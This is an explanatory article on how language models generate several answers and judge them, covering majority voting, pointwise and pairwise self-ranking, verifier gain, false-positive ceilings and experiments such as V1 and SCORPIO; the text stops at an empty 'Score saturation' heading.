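# When language models judge their own outputs: self-ranking, self-preference and reliability

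## How a model produces several answers and judges them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers use this variation by collecting several answers and returning only one, which a person, a test suite or a second model could pick. In self-ranking, the model that wrote the candidates (several outputs for the same prompt) puts them in order or names the best one. In self-verification, a closely related task, the model judges whether one of its own answers is correct.

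Neither task needs an answer key or another model, so both are easy to set up. But the model relies on the same training to check an answer as it did to produce it. Judging well makes the final output more reliable than a single attempt, but a mistake in judging leaves the user with a wrong answer that appears to have been checked.

### The generate-and-judge loop

In a hypothetical example, a programmer wants a function that takes a list of meetings with start and end times and returns the smallest number of rooms needed. A room becomes free as soon as a meeting ends, so a meeting that ends at 10:00 and one that starts at 10:00 can share it. The programmer has a model write the function sixteen times. Four versions are correct. Nine make the same mistake of treating back-to-back meetings as overlapping, so they sometimes return too high a number. The other three each have a different bug.

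The loop begins with sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a setting called the temperature controls how the software uses those probabilities. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token ("greedy decoding"), so sixteen runs would give sixteen nearly identical functions. Above zero it draws the next token at random, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer. In *V1*, a study of models that check their own parallel attempts, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for programming problems and 1.0 for mathematics.

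Sampling several different answers can make each one less likely to be correct. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Greedy decoding solved 73.4% of the problems, while a randomly chosen sample was correct 68.5% of the time. Selecting among the samples therefore has to raise accuracy by about five points just to match greedy decoding.

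The model then scores or compares the candidates in requests called judging calls. Each prompt contains the problem, one or more candidates, and instructions. For code, Singh and colleagues tell the model to act as an expert reviewer and trace the solution by hand on test cases, including edge cases. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust). An ordinary script extracts the scores and returns the candidate with the highest one. The judge's reply is a random sample, so the same function can get a 9 in one call and a 6 in the next. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat the judging several times and average each candidate's scores.

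### Pass@1 and pass@N

Selection can raise accuracy by at most the difference between pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, and pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. In the meeting-room pool, picking at random would return a correct function one time in four, and a perfect judge would return one every time, so selection can add at most 75 percentage points on this problem. If all sixteen functions were wrong, or all sixteen were right, a perfect judge would do no better than picking at random.

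Estimating these figures takes some care. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and count the problem as solved if any of them passes its tests, but *PythonSaga* (2024), which presents a coding benchmark, notes that the result varies a lot from run to run. The usual remedy is to draw a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

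where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples from the pool all fail. For the meeting-room functions and k = 4 it is 495/1820, so pass@4 comes to 72.8%. A tempting shortcut plugs the observed pass@1 into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ and gives 68.4%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut gives consistently low estimates.

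The gap can be wide on real benchmarks. In an early demonstration, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one sample, while 250 samples included a working fix for 56%. The gap remains in stronger models. Buvanesh and colleagues cite results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks for AI agents, where going from one attempt to five adds 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

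### Choosing by agreement

The simplest way to choose among answers is majority vote, which doesn't require asking the model to judge them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which many later papers call "self-consistency". The model reasons through the question many times, a script extracts the final answer from each text, and the most common answer is chosen. The idea is that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while incorrect ones are less likely to agree. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples per question. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model had assigned to its text gave nearly the same score, 74.1%, because the model assigned its solutions similar probabilities.

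Voting fails when more samples share one wrong answer than reach the correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues describe a competition problem for which the open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions. Of these, 45 had the correct answer and 67 shared a wrong one, which came from assuming that three numbers were greater than 1 when the problem only required them to be positive. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, treat the vote as a crude ranking by frequency and replace it with a small, separately trained ranker. The ranker also uses features such as an answer's length and how much reasoning is shared among the samples that reach it. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it did better with 18 samples than voting did with 99.

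Voting in this way does not work for the sixteen meeting-room functions. One sorts the list, another keeps a queue, and the variable names differ throughout, so no two texts match and even the four correct functions are not counted as agreeing. For programs, researchers have long run every candidate on the same inputs, grouped the candidates whose outputs match, and picked from the largest group. The nine faulty functions and the four correct ones land in the same group unless the inputs include touching meetings. With such inputs they separate, and the method picks a faulty function because the faulty group is larger. The method cannot be used on a research report, which does not run and so has no outputs to compare.

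Chen and colleagues proposed universal self-consistency for such cases. They paste all the candidates into one prompt and ask the model for the most consistent response "based on majority consensus"; the model only has to reply with a candidate's number. With eight candidates per question, this came within a percentage point of majority vote on two mathematics benchmarks. On database queries, it scored 45.5% without running the queries, compared with 45.6% for voting on their results. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with sixteen candidates, perhaps because the prompts grew long and the model counts imperfectly. A larger limitation is that the model is told to choose the most typical answer, which may be wrong. On the meeting-room problem, a model that followed this instruction perfectly would return one of the nine faulty functions.

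A small change in wording can affect the result. Chen and colleagues had the model summarise government reports and asked for the most *detailed* summary instead of the most consistent one, so the model was judging quality rather than estimating a vote. This raised a standard measure of overlap with an expert's summary from 40.2 to 42.4.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) ranks candidates without votes or judging calls. It scores each one by how sharply the model's probabilities peaked while writing it, averaged over all the tokens. The software computes those probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation, and it works for code and reports as well as for numbers. On mathematics with clear final answers, it did worse than a majority vote over the same number of samples, so the paper combines the two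 by giving more confident candidates more votes.

### Pointwise, pairwise and groupwise judging

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one candidate per call. If it reads the meeting-room functions this way and gives a 10 to three of the correct ones and eight of the faulty ones, eleven candidates tie for first place. The script must then break the tie by a rule unrelated to quality, such as taking the first in the list.

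Singh and colleagues found a similar result on a real problem, which also had four correct candidates out of sixteen. The task was to match elements to groups by divisibility. The judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gave the top score to twelve of its own programs, nine of which were wrong, and gave one of the correct programs a 3. The script returned the first program in the list, which was too slow for large inputs.

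In pairwise judging, the model sees two candidates side by side and rates each one. If the candidates are two meeting-room functions, the judge may notice that one uses "less than" where the other uses "less than or equal to", a detail that nothing would draw its attention to if it saw only one function. It then has to work out which function handles back-to-back meetings correctly.

Singh and colleagues turn the pairwise ratings into one ranking by giving each candidate a weighted win rate, in which a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. The weight of a comparison is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, the largest possible difference, with a minimum of 0.1. A function that beats one candidate by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 5 to 6 has weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so it scores 0.67/0.78, or 0.86, where a plain win rate would give 0.5. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs,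 which is too many to judge routinely, so the method compares each candidate with at least two others and uses the remaining calls on pairs with close scores. On the divisibility problem, this procedure picked a correct program.

Pairwise judging can also go wrong. In another of their problems, only one of the sixteen programs was correct. Pointwise judging gave all sixteen a 10, and the tie-break happened to return the correct one. Pairwise judging chose a program with a counting bug and ranked the correct one far down the list. Their explanation is that when candidates look alike, pairwise judging can give too much weight to small differences in style.

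Groupwise judging compares several candidates per call. SCORPIO, the method of Buvanesh and colleagues, shuffles the pool, splits it into groups of four, and has the model compare and rate the members of each group. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages each candidate's ratings. To test how the other candidates affect a rating, they took one wrong solution to the competition problem with the popular wrong answer and had the model judge it twenty times in each format. The solution received a 10 nineteen times when judged alone, but a 1 or a 2 seventeen times when judged in random groups of four. In one of those group calls, three solutions shared the wrong answer and the fourth had the right one, and the disagreement led the judge to find the faulty assumption. Reshuffling is useful because some groups would offer no such disagreement, such as four meeting-room functions that all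 mishandle touching meetings.

### Choosing is different from revising

All these methods return one of the candidates word for word. In revision, the model reads one or more answers and writes a new one. The new answer can be correct even when no candidate was, which is impossible with selection, but it can also lose something that a candidate got right. A model that merged the sixteen meeting-room functions into one might well keep the comparison that nine of them share.

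Recursive Self-Aggregation is a method that repeatedly merges small sets of a model's answers into new ones. Singh and colleagues found that, on coding problems, the pool became less likely to contain at least one correct answer as the rounds went on. Revision can also be combined with selection by having the judge choose which candidates to merge next.

### Three questions about self-judgement

Studies of self-judgement measure several different abilities under similar names, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

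*Can the model tell its good outputs from its bad ones?* Buvanesh and colleagues measure how reliably a model ranks its correct outputs above its incorrect ones. They use the ranking error, which is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate in which the incorrect one scores at least as high. A tie therefore counts as an error. The meeting-room pool has 4 × 12 = 48 such pairs.

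To test whether a model accepts its own wrong answers, researchers can have it judge one answer at a time. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons about a solution and then labels it correct or incorrect. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the model labels correct.

A judge can do perfectly on one of these measures and as badly as possible on the other. Suppose a system accepts any function that scores 8 or more. A judge that gives the four correct functions a 10 and the twelve faulty ones a 9 has a ranking error of zero and a false positive rate of 100%. It always picks a correct function from this pool, but from a pool with no correct function it would return a faulty one with a score of 9. A judge that gives the correct functions a 3 and the faulty ones a 4 accepts no faulty functions but ranks every one of them above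 every correct one.

The sixteen functions cannot show whether the model prefers its own work to someone else's, because one model wrote them all. If the judge added a point to everything it wrote, their order would stay the same, at least until scores reached the maximum of 10. Testing for this preference therefore requires work by a second author. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask a judge to compare its own answer with another model's on tasks with known solutions. They present each pair in both orders so that position does not decide the verdict. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is the correct one, and harmful when the judge favours its own wrong answer over a correct rival.

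A raw count of how often a model picks its own answer combines justified and harmful self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that beats a much weaker rival every time is right to prefer its own answer every time. But if the judge's own function mishandles back-to-back meetings and the rival's does not, choosing its own is harmful.

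## What theory says selection can and cannot gain

How much a judge helps depends on the mistakes it makes and on how often the model was already right. The easiest loop to analyse is rejection sampling, in which the model answers, judges its answer, returns it if the verdict is "correct", and otherwise tries again.

### Verifier gain

Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly. As a judge, it accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are correct and the judge accepts 36 of them; 60 are wrong and it accepts 18. So 36 of the 54 accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%. Lu and colleagues call the difference between this share and the model's own accuracy the verifier gain, which here is 26.7 percentage points. If a is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f its false positive rate, then

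gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a.

The gain shrinks quickly as the false positive rate goes up, even though the judge still accepts 90% of the correct answers:

| False positive rate | Correct answers accepted, of 40 | Wrong answers accepted, of 60 | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 | 18 | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| 70% | 36 | 42 | 46.2% | 6.2 points |
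| 90% | 36 | 54 | 40.0% | 0 |

Before judging, the odds that an answer is correct are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 3 in the first row, and raises them to 2 to 1. The gain in odds depends only on this ratio, so a strict judge that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones produces the same gain, but it needs about 5.6 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.9. When t equals f, the judge adds nothing. The pointwise judge came close to adding nothing in the meeting-room example, where 27.3% of its top-scoring functions were correct, compared with 25% of the whole pool.

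The same error rates also produce a smaller gain when the model's accuracy is very low or very high. With t at 90% and f at 30%, the gain is 8.6 points for a model that is right 5% of the time and 6.4 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

Verifier gain assumes a loop with unlimited attempts. If the loop is limited to three attempts and returns its last answer when the judge rejects all three, the model in the first row reaches 61.0%. With ten attempts, it reaches 66.6%. Lu and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with real resampling for 144 pairings of twelve models, with up to ten attempts per problem. As expected, the predicted gains matched the actual ones more closely at ten attempts than at three. The formula also assumes that the model has some chance of solving the problem.

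### Why pooled figures flatter the loop

The 40% in this example is an average, so it doesn't show how the correct answers are spread over the problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy is still 40%. The judge again accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones.

Out of 100 attempts at the first problem, the judge accepts 72 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, so resampling until acceptance returns a correct answer 92.3% of the time. On the second problem, resampling continues until the judge accepts a wrong answer, so the result is always wrong. The average accuracy over the two problems is 46.2%, not 66.7%, and the gain is 6.2 points instead of 26.7.

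The pooled calculation goes wrong because it gives equal weight to each accepted answer rather than to each problem. With 100 attempts at each problem, the judge accepts 78 answers to the first and only 30 to the second, so the easy problem counts for more. Of those 108 accepted answers, 72 are correct, which gives 66.7%. But a user who asks both questions wants one answer to each. The pooled figure is right for a different system, one that makes a single attempt and returns nothing if the judge rejects it. Two thirds of the answers from that system would be correct, and 46% of requests would get no answer.

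For any similar mixture of easy and hard problems, calculating from the average accuracy overestimates the share of accepted answers that are correct, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same across problems and it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Under these conditions, the share rises more and more slowly as accuracy increases, so its average over unequal problems is lower than its value at the average accuracy.

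Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove a matching result for pass@N. If s is the average accuracy, the formula 1 − (1 − s)^N overstates pass@N whenever problems differ in difficulty. For the two problems above and four attempts, it gives 87.0%, while the true figure is 49.9%. (On a single problem the same shortcut tends to err low, for a different reason: there the accuracy is itself an estimate from a limited sample.)

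### The ceiling set by false positives

More attempts cannot make up for a judge that accepts wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that each attempt is a new draw from the same model and goes through the same check. A bigger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it doesn't change the chance that a passing answer is wrong. On a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, the judge with a 30% false positive rate therefore limits the loop's accuracy to 66.7%, whether it is allowed ten attempts or a million. A stronger model that solves the problem 70% of the time on its first attempt is more accurate than the loop at any budget.

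Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted every program that passed the benchmark's original unit tests, then used much larger hidden test sets to find which of those were wrong. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Several of these models would not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The verifier gain formula predicts part of this pattern, since a model that writes more wrong programs has more chances for one to pass the same tests.

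They also modelled repeated attempts, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama has an 87% chance of solving an easy task on each attempt and a 13% chance of solving a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 83.5% are correct. A rejection suggests that the task is hard, so the probability that it is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. As a result, only 58.0% of programs that pass on the second attempt are correct, and 41.8% of those that pass on the third. With unlimited attempts, the loop returns a correct program for 71.6% of tasks, compared with 55.9% for a single attempt. This is still well below the 83.5% accuracy of programs that pass on the first attempt.

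In this theoretical model, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when computing is free. In their experiment, Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit and found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models they show. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero. With further attempts, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

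Their argument assumes a check that gives a fixed verdict on each program, as unit tests do. A language model may accept an answer in one judging call and reject it in the next, so asking again can raise the ceiling, but only to the extent that the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose a loop returns an answer only after two acceptances, and the judge's mistakes on the two calls are unrelated. The judge then accepts 81% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones on both calls, and the ceiling on the 40% problem rises from 66.7% to 85.7%. If the judge instead accepts the same wrong answers every time, the second call does not help.

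### What repeated judging can repair

Buvanesh and colleagues separate random from systematic mistakes in ranking. Take one correct and one incorrect candidate. Let Z be 1 if the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high, and 0 otherwise, and let p be the chance that Z is 1. Since Z is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so the average of Z² is also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

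p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias. A perfect judge would have an average Z of 0, and this judge's average differs from 0 by p. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the verdict changes from one run to the next. Averaging both terms over all correct–incorrect pairs gives the expected ranking error.

For a single pair, the split adds no information beyond p, but across many pairs it can distinguish judges with the same ranking error. A judge that misranks every pair half the time has a ranking error of 50%, half of it bias and half variance. A judge that always ranks half the pairs correctly and always misranks the other half has the same error, but all of it is bias, so asking that judge again doesn't change its rankings.

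Now suppose the judge compares one pair 25 times independently and a script takes the majority verdict. The majority is wrong about 15% of the time if p is 0.4, and about 85% of the time if p is 0.6. The variance falls from 0.24 to 0.13 in both cases, but the squared bias falls from 0.16 to 0.02 in the first and rises from 0.36 to 0.72 in the second. If half of the pairs are of each kind, the ranking error is 50% both before and after the extra calls. The rankings now agree with each other more often, so a developer who measured only consistency would think the judge had improved.

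The 25 judgements are independent because each is a fresh random sample, but they all have the same p. If training left a model treating back-to-back meetings as overlapping, most of its judging calls will favour the faulty functions, and adding calls will make the combined verdict more likely to favour them. When Buvanesh and colleagues added judging calls, the variance kept falling while the bias levelled off.

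SCORPIO and similar methods average scores instead of counting verdicts, so the outcome depends on the expected scores. Averaging helps if the correct candidate has the higher expected score and hurts if it has the lower one. A majority vote can give a different result. Suppose a judge always gives the correct candidate a 7, and gives the incorrect one a 6 on 60% of calls and a 10 on the other 40%. A single call misranks the pair 40% of the time, so a majority over many comparisons would get it right. But the incorrect candidate's average is 7.6, so averaging over many calls gets it wrong almost every time.

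### What more votes converge on

A majority vote over final answers behaves the same way, with the candidates as voters. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that the chance of the correct answer outvoting a wrong one tends to 1 if the model produces the correct answer more often than the wrong one, to 0 if less often, and to one half if the two are equally likely.

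*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) has a bound on how fast this happens. Let γ be the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up, as a difference in probability, and let m be the number of possible answers. With K independent samples, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2).

The proof compares the most common answer with each rival. Each sample changes the difference between their vote counts by at most one, and on average moves it by at least γ in the leader's favour. The chance that the leader is not ahead after K samples therefore shrinks exponentially with K, and adding up these chances for all m − 1 rivals gives the bound. With five possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, 300 samples are enough to be 99% certain that the most common answer wins the vote. Halving the lead quadruples the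 number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

The formula has no term for correctness. Of the 128 solutions to the competition problem in the previous section, 67 gave the same wrong answer and 45 gave the correct one. If these shares match the model's true probabilities, then by a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), a vote has at most an 18% chance of picking the correct answer with 100 samples and at most a 3% chance with 200.

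Voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the "modal ceiling". Pass@N keeps rising towards the share of problems that the model can ever solve. The difference consists of problems that the model sometimes answers correctly but voting gets wrong.

The accuracy of a majority vote can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Suppose every problem has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model is right 60% of the time on half of the problems and 45% of the time on the rest. A single sample is correct 52.5% of the time. A vote over 25 samples is correct 57.6% of the time, because the first group improves faster than the second gets worse. With enough samples, the vote is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls toward 50%.

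*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows how the chance that a majority is right depends on its size when independent voters choose between two answers. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of 14 voters is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the split is 8 to 6, and 99.98% when it is 12 to 2. If each voter is right only 30% of the time, the 8-to-6 majority is right 15.5% of the time and the 12-to-2 majority 0.02% of the time. Near-unanimous agreement among a model's candidates is therefore strong evidence for their answer only if there is some other reason to think the model is usually right on that kind of problem.

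### The objection that a model cannot learn from itself

A judge helps only if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and information theory gives a general reason to doubt that a model can do this with its own work. The data-processing inequality implies that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The candidate a model selects therefore contains no more information about the right answer than the model and the prompt already did, however many candidates the model writes and scores.

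Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but argue that it leaves room for improvement, because a model may contain knowledge that takes more computation to extract than a single attempt provides. Similarly, the numbers given in a sudoku puzzle contain all the information needed to solve it, but someone still has to work out the solution.

Their formal version of this idea is called sharpening, which means shifting the model's output towards the responses with the highest self-reward. A self-reward is any score that comes from the model alone, such as a judge's rating, an answer's share of the vote, or the total probability the model assigns to a response. Their proofs use the total probability because it is the easiest to analyse.

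A model can assign its highest probability to a response that greedy decoding misses. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, so each full response beginning with A has probability 0.06. One continuation of B has probability 0.9, so that full response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a 0.06 response, but drawing a few samples and keeping the one with the highest total probability will usually find the 0.36 response. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response only when that response has a probability above one half. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method is efficient on all inputs.

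How much sampling this takes depends on how often the model produces its best response. Huang and colleagues measure that frequency with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the top response. It is about 2.8 if that probability is 0.36, and 10,000 if the model gives the response once in 10,000 tries. They prove that, for methods that can only draw responses and read their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. The results on training a model to give its best response directly also assume that the new model can represent the selected responses, and some of the reinforcement learning results further assume that the top response beats all others by a fixed margin.

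These theorems are about finding the response with the highest self-reward. To test the assumption that this response is also a good one, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from several small models and kept the most probable. This beat a random sample for every combination of model and task, and often beat greedy decoding. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that short responses tend to have higher total probability, so the method picked answers that skipped the reasoning.

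Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure directly how much a model's judgement adds. Their generation–verification gap is the average quality of a model's answers after weighting each one by the judge's score, minus the average quality before weighting. If w is the weight and u the true quality, the gap on one prompt works out as

gap = Cov(w, u) / (average of w).

The gap is positive when the weights correlate with quality and zero when they do not. If the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, and u is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the gap is the verifier gain on that prompt. Song and colleagues apply the weights within each prompt before averaging over prompts, so pooling does not inflate the gap, which is 6.2 points on the two-problem test. They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest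 improvement possible on that prompt, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

A positive gap requires answers that differ in quality and a judge that can detect the difference. If the aim is to retrain the model on the selected answers, the training must also reproduce them faithfully. Song and colleagues looked for such gaps in models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own judgement changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The objection is strongest for such questions because a model that has not learned a fact has nothing to check its answer against.

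The same model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles without filtering and gained 17.0 points with it, so the objection fails there. But the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, which suggests they could not reliably check a finished grid, even though that is much simpler than filling one in. The evidence also comes from older models. Lu and colleagues measured little gain from self-verification in newer models that already check their work while solving.

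When a model does gain from judging its own answers, the gain shrinks with repeated retraining. Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on answers to GSM8K math problems that the models themselves had accepted. The gain from selection fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. They also tracked pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter model, and it rose for small k but fell for large k. A likely reason is that the model failed to recognise some rare correct answers when judging, so retraining made it less likely to produce them.

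## Experiments in which models rank their own answers

How much a model gains from judging its own answers depends on how often it misjudges them, which only experiments can measure. In early experiments, models from 2023 and 2024 gained little or nothing. In two studies from 2026, models gained more when each model compared its own answers with one another, although they still did not select many of the correct answers.

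### Early doubts

In 2023, several research groups reported that language models could find and fix mistakes in their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-ran some of these experiments in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and traced the improvement to the use of an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again. A script checked each answer against the key and stopped the loop once the answer was correct, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With this help, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

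Without the answer key, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and accuracy fell. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on GSM8K and only 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of GSM8K, and Meta's Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Milder instructions led to smaller drops. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by half a point when the prompt told it to verify its answer and explain, but none of the wordings raised accuracy.

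GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct answer wrong than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options look plausible, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them. The experiment tests revision as well as judgement, but Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to judgement, because a model that could identify its correct answers would have kept them.

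"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" shows how unfair comparisons can make self-correction look useful. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single attempt. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. In another experiment, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and self-correction raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. However, the original prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all the words. With a prompt that did, the model included 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

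Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested selection without rewriting. In the first phase, a model writes several answers to a question at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers score one chosen at random. In the second, the model reads the same answers and names the best, and the researchers score its choice. Both scored answers come from the same pool, so any difference between the scores is due to the model's choice.

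One study tested 14 models on grade-school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Letting a model choose among its own answers beat picking one at random by a statistically significant margin in only two cases, both on trivia: Llama-2 70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. Some models chose worse than chance, including the smallest Llama-2 base model, which fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia. Giving the model more worked examples of judging, or examples with written reasoning, did not reliably help.

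These results support the paper's hypothesis that models are not *reliably* better at choosing an answer than at producing one, although choosing sometimes helped. GPT-4-turbo improved on all three tasks it was tested on, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the other strong models also tended to improve slightly. Some of these models had little room to improve. For example, a random GPT-4-turbo answer to a GSM8K problem was already correct 93.6% of the time. A small gain can therefore occur because the model judges poorly or because its candidate answers differ little in quality.

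In a further test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions, and the models then picked the right answer far more often than chance. This suggests that the models could follow the instruction to pick the best answer but had trouble recognising their own plausible mistakes.

### Pairwise tournaments

Singh and colleagues used newer models that reason at length before giving a verdict, and had each model judge its own candidates in pairs. Their method, V1, ranks the candidates by the weighted win rate described earlier, in which a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. A tie counts as half a win with the minimum weight of 0.1, so it pulls a candidate's score only slightly towards 0.5.

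With sixteen candidates and a limit of three calls per candidate, the judge can compare 48 of the 120 possible pairs. V1 chooses these pairs in two phases. The coverage phase compares every candidate with at least two others, because a single unlucky comparison could otherwise leave a correct answer ranked too low. It starts with random pairs, then matches each candidate that still needs an opponent with the available candidate whose score is closest. This phase takes about sixteen comparisons.

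The remaining calls go to a Swiss phase, named after a format used in chess tournaments. The software sorts the candidates by score and works down the list, pairing each with a close-scoring candidate from the next eight places. It then updates the scores and repeats. The reasoning is that comparing near-equals can change the order, while the result of comparing the top and bottom candidates is usually predictable.

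On CodeContests, a set of 165 competitive programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.1% when it judged its candidate answers one at a time and 73.3% when it judged them in pairs, a difference of twelve problems. Judging in pairs also raised the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. On LiveCodeBench v5, another set of programming problems, the gains were 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 for Qwen. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, they were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but the test has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to three and two problems.

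Pairwise judging used more calls per candidate than pointwise judging in these tests, which could explain part of the improvement, so Singh and colleagues also compared the methods with 64 total calls each. On the programming benchmarks, Qwen averaged about 33% when it wrote 32 candidates and scored each once, and 45% when it wrote 16 and compared 48 pairs.

The largest reported improvement is on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, where GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 63.9%. Unlike the 7.3-point gain on CodeContests, this 23.7-point gain is measured from the accuracy of a single attempt, so it includes the effects of both sampling and selection, and the two gains are not comparable. Accuracy on medium problems rose 15.4 points by the same measure. On easy problems, single attempts were already right 99.3% of the time.

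They also tried the method on real software. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 reported issues from Python projects, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each. The same model then judged the patches, seeing the issue but not the surrounding code or any test results. Taking the first patch resolved 79 issues (26.3%), choosing by pointwise judging resolved 85 (28.3%), and choosing by pairwise judging resolved 100 (33.3%).

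One of these issues came from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which could not save a figure with a draggable legend. Pointwise judging chose a patch that changed only the legend. Pairwise judging chose one that fixed the underlying fault by changing the code shared by draggable legends and annotations. On an issue in Django, a web framework, pairwise judging led to a worse choice. The correct patch was a few lines long, but the judge preferred a longer one that edited two files and introduced new errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that the longer patch looked more thorough.

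### Score saturation

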